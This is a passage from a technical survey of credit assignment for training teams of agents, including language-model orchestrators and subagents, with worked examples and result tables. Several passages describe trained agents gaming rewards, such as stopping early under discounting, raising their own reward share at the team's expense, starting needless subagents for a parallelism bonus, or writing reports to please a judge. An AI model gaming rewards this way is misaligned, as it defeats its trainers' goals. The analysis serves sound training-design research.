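| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

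The planned test covered the three lowest rates. At those rates, the copy trained on the contribution estimate beat the one trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a lead this large in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments. The best rate for the contribution estimate was also twice the best rate for shared reward. When each signal was used at its best rate, the contribution estimate gained 5.5 points more than shared reward, but the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 20.0.

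The result for winner-take-all is less clear. The contribution estimate beat it in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.071), and winner-take-all did better at the middle rate. But the random router removes winner-take-all's bias, and with nine agents, winner-take-all also had only about a third of the noise of shared reward. The comparison doesn't show how winner-take-all would do with a router that reads the answers.

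The random router also limits the main result. It ignores the answers, so no agent can affect another's chance of being picked, and each agent in effect learns to be right by itself. The experiment shows that removing teammates' luck helps, but not that the signal works when agents interact. All the training used one model and one dataset, although the hybrid's noise ratio was similar (0.70) on a second set of mathematics problems.

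GRPO creates a further problem because it divides each group's signals by their standard deviation, which scales a signal with little variation back up. When Ben-Gal and Tong applied this division, the hybrid's ratio rose from 0.73 to 1.92. Groups with identical rewards probably add to the effect. They produce no update under shared reward, but the hybrid's values within them usually differ slightly, and the division magnifies those differences.

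### Other comparisons from 2026

Independent results also suggest that the size of the team matters. *COSAC* tests agents that act in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier actions. Its method fits the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent, using regression on the training batch. It then samples how the agents' policies might have continued after other actions and scores these continuations with the fitted sum, so it needs no extra reward evaluations. In simulated teams with equal numbers of reward evaluations, the shortfall from the best possible reward was

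| Agents | Shared reward | Fitted contributions | Contributions from replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

Shared reward was best with two agents, about equal to the fitted contributions with four, and clearly worse with ten. Replay did badly at every size because the replays used up reward evaluations and left fewer updates. The fitted contributions also depend on a suitable model. In a game where two agents scored when their actions were both odd or both even, a model that summed separate terms gave a shortfall of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for shared reward. Adding a term for each pair of actions lowered the model's shortfall to 0.084.

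Replay did much better in *The Trace Is the State*, where a two-agent team trained with it scored 82.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 74.5% with shared reward. Each method had five training runs and eight final answers per training problem. For replay, the first agent wrote two drafts and the second agent continued each one four times. These replays also served as training data for the second agent, whereas *COSAC* counts replays as overhead. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers.

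Removing an agent altogether has produced mixed results. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, removal beat shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the same 500 problems with four models trained by GRPO. On a smaller competition set, it gained at least 10 points with three of the models and lost 12.5 with the fourth. It also used more computation because the remaining agent had to answer again.

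*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found removal slightly worse than shared reward. Its agents each describe one region of a chest X-ray, and another agent combines their notes into a report. On one dataset, a measure of clinical accuracy was 0.556 with shared reward and 0.518 with removal, and a second dataset showed the same gap. The paper suggests that the combining agent behaves differently when a region's notes are missing. That would not bias a plain policy gradient update, since the report written without those notes doesn't depend on them, but it could make that report's score a poor baseline.

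### Testing a signal before training

These results support testing each signal on the team in question. A trainer can do most of this before any full training run.

1. Check what the baseline reads. It must not use the agent's own output. If the update also subtracts the mean of the agent's other answers to the same problem, the baseline must ignore those answers too. Ben-Gal and Tong computed the bias exactly in 40 small systems where the baseline excluded only the current answer. Its median size was 17% of the true gradient, and in the worst case it was more than twice as large as the gradient. The trainer should reject biased signals at this point, because the noise ratio can make them look good. Winner-take-all had a lower ratio than the hybrid.

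2. Measure the noise ratio. Save the agents early and late in a pilot run, and collect one set of rollouts from each checkpoint. Compute every signal's update on those same rollouts, using the exact update rule planned for training, including any standardization or clipping. Average the squared length of the updates over problems and divide by the figure for shared reward. This should be done separately for each agent, since the one the router prefers may gain nothing. If the average update isn't small compared with the noise, its squared length should be subtracted from both figures first.

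3. Account for the cost. If a signal costs c times as much per rollout, the same budget would buy c times as many rollouts with shared reward and divide its variance by c. The signal is therefore worth using only if c times its noise ratio is below 1. A ratio of 0.73 does not justify a 50% increase in cost, because 1.5 × 0.73 is about 1.1. A ratio of 0.09 would justify a tenfold increase.

4. Compare learning rates. Train with each signal at several rates, using the same starting weights and problems for every signal, and count collapsed runs as well as average gains. Then compare the signals at their own best rates, chosen on different runs from those used for the comparison. A single shared rate can mislead in either direction. At 0.00001, the contribution estimate led shared reward by only 2 points in the nine-agent test, and at 0.00002 it led by 20, mostly because several shared-reward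 copies had collapsed.

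## Carrying credit back across a long delay

The contribution signals above divide a late outcome among agents, but in a long task it must also be divided among turns. In the counting example with ten agents and 64 turns each, getting a clear signal for one action took about 2,600 episodes with shared reward. If each agent's reward counts only its own good actions, it takes about 250 episodes, and the remaining noise comes from the agent's other 63 turns. If each turn instead gets its own team total, it takes 36. When reward is divided by both agent and turn, no other action adds noise.

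Few real tasks supply a score for every turn, so the trainer has to construct one.

### Discounting and temporal-difference learning

The simplest rule gives recent actions more credit. With a discount γ slightly below 1, the action at turn t gets γ^(T−t) × G. If γ is 0.95 and the task takes 64 turns, the first turn gets about 4% as much credit as the last. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) calls crediting by recency naive. The rule fails whenever the decisive action comes early. If the only reward comes at the end, discounting also doesn't reduce noise relative to signal, because it shrinks an early action's signal and noise by the same factor. It helps with noise only when rewards arrive along the way and the distant ones have little to do with the action.

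Temporal-difference learning uses a critic V(s) that predicts the outcome from the situation s. After a move from s to s′ with immediate reward r, the trainer shifts V(s) towards r + γV(s′) and uses the difference, r + γV(s′) − V(s), as the action's advantage. An action that leads to a promising situation therefore gets credit immediately.

However, the critic first has to learn which situations are promising, and in the simplest version this knowledge moves back one turn per episode. The first success changes only the value of the last situation, the second also changes the one before it, and over 64 turns the value of the first situation doesn't change until the 64th success. With a step size of 0.1, that first change is 10^−64 of the reward. Targets that include several turns of actual rewards carry the information back faster but add the noise from those turns. The method also fails if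 the critic's input leaves out something that matters later, such as whether the agent is carrying a key.

### Redistributing the return

*RUDDER* (2018) replaces the late reward with earlier ones. A network that reads the episode in order learns to predict the final return by ordinary regression on complete episodes. If g_t is its prediction after turn t, the redistributed reward for that turn is the change in the prediction:

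r̂_t = g_t − g_{t−1}

Suppose an agent takes a key on its first turn with probability 0.25, then walks for a while and tries a door. The door opens 90% of the time with the key and 10% of the time without it, and opening it earns a reward of 1. The predicted return is therefore 0.3 at the start, and 0.9 or 0.1 after the first turn.

| Episode | First turn | Middle turns | Last turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
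| Takes the key, door opens | +0.6 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Takes the key, door stays shut | +0.6 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Leaves the key, door opens | −0.2 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Leaves the key, door stays shut | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

An outcome reward with a baseline of 0.3 would give every turn the amount in the last column. Redistribution gives the key the same credit whether or not the door happens to open, and gives the walk none.

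On a small test task, *RUDDER* reports the following average learning times over 100 trials:

| Delay | RUDDER | Learning from full returns | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, took almost six times as long at a delay of 35 as at 10. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed.

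The redistributed rewards are safest if each action's credit is the sum of the rewards from its own turn onward. If the trainer adds the predictor's final error to the last turn, this sum equals G − g_{t−1}, the real outcome minus a baseline that depends only on earlier turns. A poor predictor then adds noise but no bias. Crediting an action only with its own r̂_t removes the noise from later turns, but every error in the predictor becomes an error in credit.

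One such error is crediting the wrong moment. If the prediction doesn't reflect the key's importance until the agent reaches the door, the agent gets its +0.6 for reaching the door instead of for picking up the key. Predictions also change because of teammates' actions and chance events, so in a team r̂_t measures the whole turn rather than any one agent's part in it.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One fits a reward to every combination of situation and action so that the rewards in each episode sum as closely as possible to its return. Another spreads the return evenly over the turns and relies on averaging over many episodes to separate useful actions from useless ones. A third fits the return using a random sample of each episode's turns, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

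### How likely an action looks in hindsight

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) works backwards from what happened. Let π(a | s) be the probability of an action beforehand, and h(a | s, outcome) the probability that the agent took it, given what followed. For an outcome that is simply success or failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(success | s, a) = [h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)] × P(success | s)

In the key example, the agent takes the key in 25% of all episodes but in 75% of successful ones. The ratio of these frequencies is 3, and multiplying it by the overall success rate of 0.3 gives the correct success rate for taking the key, 0.9. For leaving the key, the ratio is 1/3 and the success rate is 0.1. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1. When rewards also arrive along the way, the method multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state in which it arrives.

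A second version conditions on the return Z. As Pignatelli and colleagues describe it, an action's credit is (1 − π/h) × Z. Taking the key gets (1 − 0.25/0.75) × 1 = 2/3 after a success and 0 after a failure, which averages to 0.6. Leaving it gets (1 − 0.75/0.25) × 1 = −2 after a success and 0 after a failure, which averages to −0.2. These averages equal RUDDER's credits for the first turn.

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that h is usually unknown, so the trainer has to fit a classifier that predicts the action from the situation and what came later. The correct h changes whenever the policy does, and small errors in the estimate matter when the denominator is small. A later state can also reveal too much. If it contains a transcript of everything the agent did, h is 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other action, whether or not the action helped.

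Hindsight also does not necessarily remove the noise from teammates. If four of ten agents act well in the counting example, the hindsight probability that any given agent acted well is 0.4. Each of the four that did gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5/0.4) × 4 = −1, the same as under shared reward.

### Dividing one reward over agents and turns

Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the team's reward both ways at once. Their method, TAR², gives agent i at turn t

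r_{i,t} = w′_{i,t} × w_t × G

The turn weights w_t add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights w′_{i,t} add up to 1 within each turn. If the team earns 1, a turn with weight 0.5 gets 0.5, and an agent with weight 0.4 in that turn gets 0.2. A neural network learns the weights from complete episodes, including how they ended. The trainer then adds these shares to the original reward.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is a form of potential-based shaping, so it cannot change which policy is best. But the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current situation, and theirs includes G and weights that depend on the whole episode. An agent could gain by increasing its share at the team's expense. If G is 1 and the agent's share over the episode is 0.2, it gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If another action lowers G to 0.9 but raises the share to 0.5, it gets 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35.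 The argument works if each agent's total share is the same in every episode, but the method doesn't enforce this.

TAR² was tested on one simulated battle, in which five marines fight six and all reward arrives at the end. Agents learned better with TAR² than with the undivided final reward, an even spread of that reward over turns, or AREL, an earlier method that divides the reward only over time, but they did worse than with the game's hand-designed rewards for damage and kills. The weights needed 2,000 episodes of training before the agents could usefully learn from them. A single battle is weak evidence and TAR² has no sound guarantee, so a trainer should compare it with plain shared reward.

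### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Researchers have developed cheaper methods for language-model agents, whose trainers already collect several attempts at each task for GRPO. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which looks for states that recur across those attempts, such as the same web page or the same room. It groups the actions taken from each such state and compares what followed. *State2State* (2026) gives the combined advantage as

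A = A^E + ω × A^S

where A^E is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, A^S is the advantage within the same-state group, and ω sets the weight of the second term. As *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out, A^S is the return from that turn onward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GiGPO needs no critic and no extra attempts.

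*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for a 7-billion-parameter model. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, GiGPO succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online store, GiGPO scored 72.8% and GRPO scored 66.1%.

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MileGPO* that about 74% of steps in both environments started from a state that several attempts had reached. But states that look the same can have different histories. Suppose four attempts reach the same kitchen. In two of them the agent already has the mug it needs, so it goes to the coffee machine and succeeds. In the other two it has no mug, so it opens a cupboard and later fails for other reasons. If the recorded state doesn't include what the agent is holding, GiGPO penalizes opening the cupboard, although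 that was the right move without a mug. Zhang proves that when something missing from the record determines the action, the same data can fit a world where the action helps and one where it hurts. Restoring the exact state and trying both actions would show which is the case.

GraphGPO extends GiGPO by joining all the attempts into one map of states and scoring each step by how close it brings the agent to success. Qian and colleagues found that this scoring gave identical credit to 54.4% of pairs of actions from the same state in ALFWorld, and to 72.7% in WebShop. Their method, MileGPO, adds milestones (intermediate states that successful attempts passed through) and traps (states that recur only in failed attempts).

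A state on a successful path isn't necessarily progress. If half of all attempts succeed, an irrelevant state that only two attempts visit will have a perfect record a quarter of the time. MileGPO therefore gives more weight to milestones with stronger evidence, and then checks whether reaching each one brought the agent closer to success than the other actions taken from the same state. Success rates with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percent, show the value of these checks:

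| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| Milestones weighted by evidence | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6 | 78.6 |

Adding unweighted milestones lowered success in both environments. However, the differences are only a few points, and most of the figures come from three random seeds that varied the testing but not the training.

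### Hindsight scores from the model itself

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the model itself to estimate h instead of training a classifier. After a successful attempt, the trainer adds the outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each of its actions. This only requires scoring existing text, which took about 8.3% of training time. The trainer divides each action's score by the average score in the same attempt, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. It then standardizes the result within the group and adds this hindsight term to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it sets any negative hindsight term to zero.

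| Success rate (%) | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B model | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| ALFWorld, 7B model | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| WebShop, 1.5B model | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| WebShop, 7B model | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |

HCAPO clearly beats GRPO, but its lead over GiGPO is mostly smaller than the variation between runs. Spreading credit to neighbouring turns raised HCAPO's ALFWorld result to 96.9% with the larger model. HCAPO agents took about 5.8 steps per WebShop task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

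Hindsight in the original sense may contribute little to these gains. The original ratio compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, while HCAPO divides the probability with that knowledge by the average for actions in the same attempt. Suppose that average is 0.8. A routine action with probability 0.95 both before and after the outcome is known should have a ratio of 1, but gets 0.95/0.8 = 1.19. A crucial action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 should have a ratio of 4, but gets 0.5. HCAPO may therefore be rewarding actions that look obvious. Dividing by the model's probability for the same action without the outcome would test this, but would require a second scoring pass.

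### Running the acceptance checks early

Some tasks come with a list of automatic checks that decide whether the final result is acceptable. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, rerun these checks after every turn. If Φ_t is the fraction that pass after turn t, the turn earns

r_t = c × (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

with c set to 0.5. An attempt's total score is its outcome reward plus these progress rewards. Each turn's advantage has two parts. One compares the attempt's total score with those of other attempts at the same task. The other takes the outcome reward plus the progress still to come from that turn onward, and subtracts the average over all turns in the group.

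In their example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others. One attempt reads the list of alarms and stops. A second moves the alarm and switches off one of the others, and a third completes the task. GRPO gives the first two attempts the same penalty. ProCredit gives every turn in the first an advantage of −1.44, while the turns in the second range from −0.69 to −1.02. It still penalizes useful steps in a failed attempt, but less. Reading the list gets the same credit as the alarm change that follows it, because no progress is made before either one. A pointless query there would get the same credit, so the checks cannot distinguish necessary preparation from wasted turns.

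The main test was AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across simulated apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs per method.

| Method | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best of four outcome-only methods | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
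| ProCredit with a discount of 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Rewarding final progress without crediting particular turns did not reliably help. ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method almost disappeared with the largest model. Ma and colleagues point out that larger models have fewer groups in which every attempt fails. Such groups provide no training signal under GRPO, but more than half of them contained usable differences in progress when the smallest model was trained with ProCredit.

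Discounting hurt performance more than any other change. With a discount of 0.95, each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns get from later rewards by 5%, whatever the turn accomplishes. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90% of the time, and the models learned to stop early. On hard tasks, the 9B model's attempts shrank from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. GiGPO uses the same discount by default. When Ma and colleagues gave it ProCredit's progress rewards, removing the discount raised its score with the 35B model from 57.0% to 74.4%.

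ProCredit requires access to the environment's state and checks that can pass one at a time. If all the checks pass on the last turn, it provides little more training signal than GRPO. When success isn't assured, partial credit can also reward an agent that never succeeds more than one that sometimes does. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, while one that always passes 90% of the checks but never succeeds averages 0.45. If several agents act in the same turn, the trainer still has to divide credit for the progress among them.

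### Credit from the agent's own citations

Research tasks often have no intermediate checks. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the summaries that an agent writes when its context fills up. It prompts the agent to cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, then multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a weight during training.

An agent might simply cite everything, so the trainer checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same turn if they return largely the same documents. The rules are:

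- In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets a weight β above 1. The weight is higher if at least two successful attempts cite the turn and no failed attempt does. It drops to 1 if any failed attempt cites it too.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets an extra penalty if at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt does. Otherwise its weight is 1.

The second and third rules for successful attempts correct a bias that citations alone would introduce. Suppose an irrelevant search appears equally often in successes and failures, with advantages of +1 and −1, and β is 2. Without the comparison, the search's average update is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5, so the agent learns to repeat a useless search because it tends to cite that search. Setting the weight to 1 when both kinds of attempt cite the search makes the average zero.

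The main test used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches. Accuracy in percent was

| Method | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Summaries without citations | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| ECHO, which credits turns the agent chose to keep | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| Citations without comparison across attempts | 28.9 | 41.0 |
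| Comparison across attempts, random citations | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| Self-Credit without the extra penalty | 26.5 | 34.9 |

With the smaller model, unchecked citations did worse than summaries with no citations. Removing the extra penalty for repeated failures hurt performance most at both model sizes, and the smaller model then searched excessively and often failed to commit to an answer. The test set has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over the best alternative is about seven questions with the smaller model and five with the larger.

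Yin and colleagues assume that turns in different attempts can be matched and that each turn contributes to the outcome independently. The second assumption is doubtful for research, where one document may be useful only because of another.

### Rare success and late rewards

Delay may not be the main obstacle. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solve a model in which an agent chooses a series of M velocities and nearly all its reward depends on whether it ends up close to a target. A smaller target makes good actions rarer, and a larger M makes more actions share the same reward, so the two difficulties can vary separately.

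Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and roughly as e^(d²/2)/d² with the initial distance d from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size. Learning takes about a thousand times longer from d = 5 than from d = 3. The number of velocities doesn't affect how long the agent takes to learn to reach the target. The late reward only adds a second phase, in which the agent straightens its path to save effort. Adjusting the agent's exploration as it improves makes learning time grow with the cube of the distance instead of exponentially.

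The model leaves out noise in the updates, the main problem with delay described so far. Vastola and Rajan assume a small learning rate and many episodes, so the noise averages out. Under the same assumption, shared reward in the counting example would train 101 agents as fast as two, because the mean update is 1/4 for any team size. Their result therefore concerns the number of noise-free updates, not the number of episodes needed to make each update accurate.

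Other assumptions make delay easier to handle. Each time step has its own parameters, the policy is linear, and there is only one agent. Its actions don't change what it observes, and their effects add up, so a later velocity can correct an earlier mistake. In many agent tasks, one mistake causes failure, so a longer task makes success rarer as well as later. If each of 64 turns must go right and each does so 90% of the time, the agent succeeds about once in 850 attempts.

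Dividing credit more finely cannot help when every attempt earns zero, because there is no reward to divide. A trainer should first check how often all the attempts at a task fail. If this is common, easier tasks or rewards for verified progress are likely to help more than dividing the final reward better.

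## Training teams of language-model agents from one final result

When an orchestrator splits a research question among subagents, the only reward available for training is often whether the final answer was right. Most of the methods described so far assume a fixed set of agents choosing from short lists of actions, which rarely describes language-model teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes the differences. Every action is a piece of text, so a method such as COMA cannot sum over the alternatives. Agents can write anything to each other, and one critical remark may matter more than hundreds of routine steps. Their roles differ, and the orchestrator decides how many subagents to start, so one attempt may have no fifth subagent, or one that does a different job from the fifth in another attempt.

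Reruns also take a lot of compute. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can start up to 100 subagents and take 1,500 steps in one attempt. A trainer who makes eight attempts at each task, as is common with GRPO, would run up to 12,000 steps per task. Exact difference rewards would require rerunning each attempt once for each subagent, with that subagent removed, for up to 800 reruns per task.

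The same model often plays every role, with different instructions for each, so an update based on a subagent's text also changes the orchestrator. If every agent's text counts equally, the orchestrator's text in a team with 16 subagents supplies only a seventeenth of the update.

### Giving every agent the final reward

The simplest option is to apply GRPO to the team unchanged. In MAGRPO, as Zhang describes it, the team attempts the same task several times, and every agent gets the team's advantage for everything it wrote. This requires no extra runs and no judgment about what each agent contributed.

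Shared reward can achieve a lot in small teams. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, the source of the Thinker and Solver example, also reports the untrained teams' accuracy on its main set of 500 mathematics problems. Its method, CCPO, removes the Thinker and compares the results.

| Model (accuracy in %) | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
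| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 base, 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

With three of the four models, shared reward alone produced more than three quarters of CCPO's total gain.

When roles earn different rewards, it helps to normalize each role's rewards separately. Suppose a searcher earns 0.1 and 0.3 in two attempts, while a writer earns 0.7 and 0.9. If the trainer pools all four rewards, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the searcher's better attempt gets an advantage of −0.63 and the writer's worse attempt gets +0.63. Normalizing by role gives each role's worse attempt −1 and its better attempt +1.

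The pooled mean is only a poor baseline, so it adds noise, which can be serious, but not bias. Zhang reports that Dr. MAS, a study of GRPO in language-model teams, traced unstable training to this kind of normalization and fixed it by normalizing per agent. The problem can arise even when all the agents share one reward. If the orchestrator calls a repair agent only after something has gone wrong, its average reward will be lower than the team's.

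### Training only the orchestrator

Another way to avoid dividing credit among agents is to train only one of them. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) applies this approach to a model with about a trillion parameters. Only the orchestrator is trained, and it learns when to start subagents and what tasks to give them. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from an intermediate stage of training. Their reports are treated like web pages or other tool results, as input to the orchestrator rather than its own output. Training began with small subagents to save computation and later moved to larger ones.

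The Kimi Team says it freezes the subagents because training them would make credit ambiguous and training unstable. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents worked well. Freezing them removes the need to work out which ones deserved the reward, and it lets the orchestrator learn to work with subagents whose behaviour stays the same.

However, freezing subagents does not remove the noise they cause, because a frozen subagent may still find a document in one attempt and miss it in the next.

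The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish is the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. r_parallel and r_finish each address a specific failure.

In serial collapse, the orchestrator reverts to doing all the work itself. Early in training it delegates badly, so delegating rarely improves the result. It then delegates less and gets fewer chances to improve. The parallel reward encourages it to keep delegating.

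But that reward creates the opposite problem, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Suppose λ₁ is 0.2. An orchestrator that works alone and succeeds 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that starts many unnecessary subagents and succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. The finish reward discourages assignments that subagents cannot complete, but the second orchestrator would get even more reward for trivial assignments, which are easy to complete.

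For this reason, the Kimi Team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. In the example, working alone then correctly scores higher, 0.70 against 0.60. The extra rewards were needed only to keep the orchestrator experimenting until it could delegate well enough to earn reward from the final result.

The choice of tasks and the time limit also encouraged delegation. Many of the training tasks required searching a large number of independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, which a single agent could hardly finish within its limit. The prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel. The limit counted what the Kimi Team calls critical steps:

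critical steps = Σ_t [ orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t ]

If a task takes 30 searches, a single agent needs 30 steps. If the agent instead uses one step to start three subagents that each run ten searches in parallel, the task takes 11 critical steps. If one subagent gets 26 of the searches and the other two get 2 each, the count is 27, so balanced delegation saves the most. However, adding 50 subagents that each take one step would leave the count at 11. Because the measure doesn't reflect wasted computation, a trainer also needs to track total tokens.

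The Kimi Team reports that accuracy and parallel work both rose steadily during training. On broad searches, using subagents raised a combined measure of precision and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5. These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they do not show whether freezing the subagents worked better than training them. Zhang notes that the published details are too sparse to reproduce the training. Moonshot later reported up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its next version, K2.6, but Zhang treats those numbers as evidence of how the system runs, not how the company trained it.

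### Training everyone and judging each report

Frozen subagents cannot get better at searching. If the trained model later plays both roles, the orchestrator also works with different subagents from the ones it trained with. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the orchestrator and subagents together, as several earlier projects had done. Their method, LEAD-RL, adds a judge to decide which subagents should share the team's credit.

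The judge is another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It sees the question, the correct answer, the subagent's assignment and report, and excerpts from what its searches returned. It does not see the team's final answer or learn whether it was right. It then gives each report one of three labels:

- Helpful: the report contains accurate, supported information that advances the research. Ruling out a plausible wrong answer counts.
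- Harmful: the report confidently makes a misleading claim. An unsuccessful search does not count as harmful.
- Neutral: everything else, including a correct guess without evidence. If the judge's stated confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the label becomes neutral.

The orchestrator always gets the team's advantage A. A subagent with a neutral report also gets A, but one with a helpful report gets it only if A is positive, and one with a harmful report only if A is negative. The trainer divides the subagents' amounts by the number of subagents with a nonzero update and multiplies them by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, so that the subagents' combined update doesn't outweigh the orchestrator's as the team grows.

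In one example, the team has to identify a cricket match from several clues and add up its extras, the runs not scored off the bat. The orchestrator picks five candidate matches and assigns each to a different subagent. Four subagents rule out their matches, and the fifth confirms its match and finds 20 extras in one innings and 14 in the other. The orchestrator correctly answers 34. If it had added wrongly, a shared reward would have penalized all five subagents despite their good work, but the judge's labels would have prevented that penalty.

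The judge in effect adds a new reward, although Wu and colleagues describe it as filtering the team's reward. Suppose the team succeeds half the time whatever one subagent writes, and the advantage is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Under shared reward, that subagent's average update is zero, as it should be. With the judge, a report judged helpful gets +1 after a success and 0 after a failure, which averages +½, and a report judged harmful averages −½. The subagent learns to write reports that the judge approves of, even though they make no difference to the team. This is useful if the judge is right, but more training will not correct the judge's mistakes.

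Wu and colleagues compared four versions of a 124-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find on the web:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 422 |
| Everyone, shared reward | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323 |
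| Everyone, judged reports | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244 |

Training only the orchestrator and training all the agents on shared reward both left the model less accurate than the starting checkpoint. Shared reward also made helpful reports rarer, as expected if it penalized good reports in failed attempts. Only LEAD-RL improved accuracy, by one percentage point. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points from chance alone. The 39% drop in critical steps is a much larger effect. The improvement in the reports is weaker evidence, because the model had trained on labels from the same rubric used to score them.

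Most of the model's progress came before reinforcement learning. The original model scored 58.0% with subagents and 59.0% without them, so delegation did not help it. Supervised training on example transcripts raised the score with subagents to 72.5%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 73.5% with subagents and 66.5% without them.

Wu and colleagues' poor result from training only the orchestrator does not refute the Kimi Team's method, because they used a different model and different tasks. They also rewarded only correct answers, without the Kimi Team's temporary rewards for parallel work.

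### Estimating what one agent added

A judge assesses the quality of a report, but a good report may have no effect on the answer. Measuring the effect requires rerunning at least part of the team.

For each attempt, CCPO needs one extra run without the Thinker. The Solver can't be removed, because then there would be no answer to grade. The Solver instead learns from a weighted mix of the team's result and the result it gets alone, with more weight on the team's result when the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

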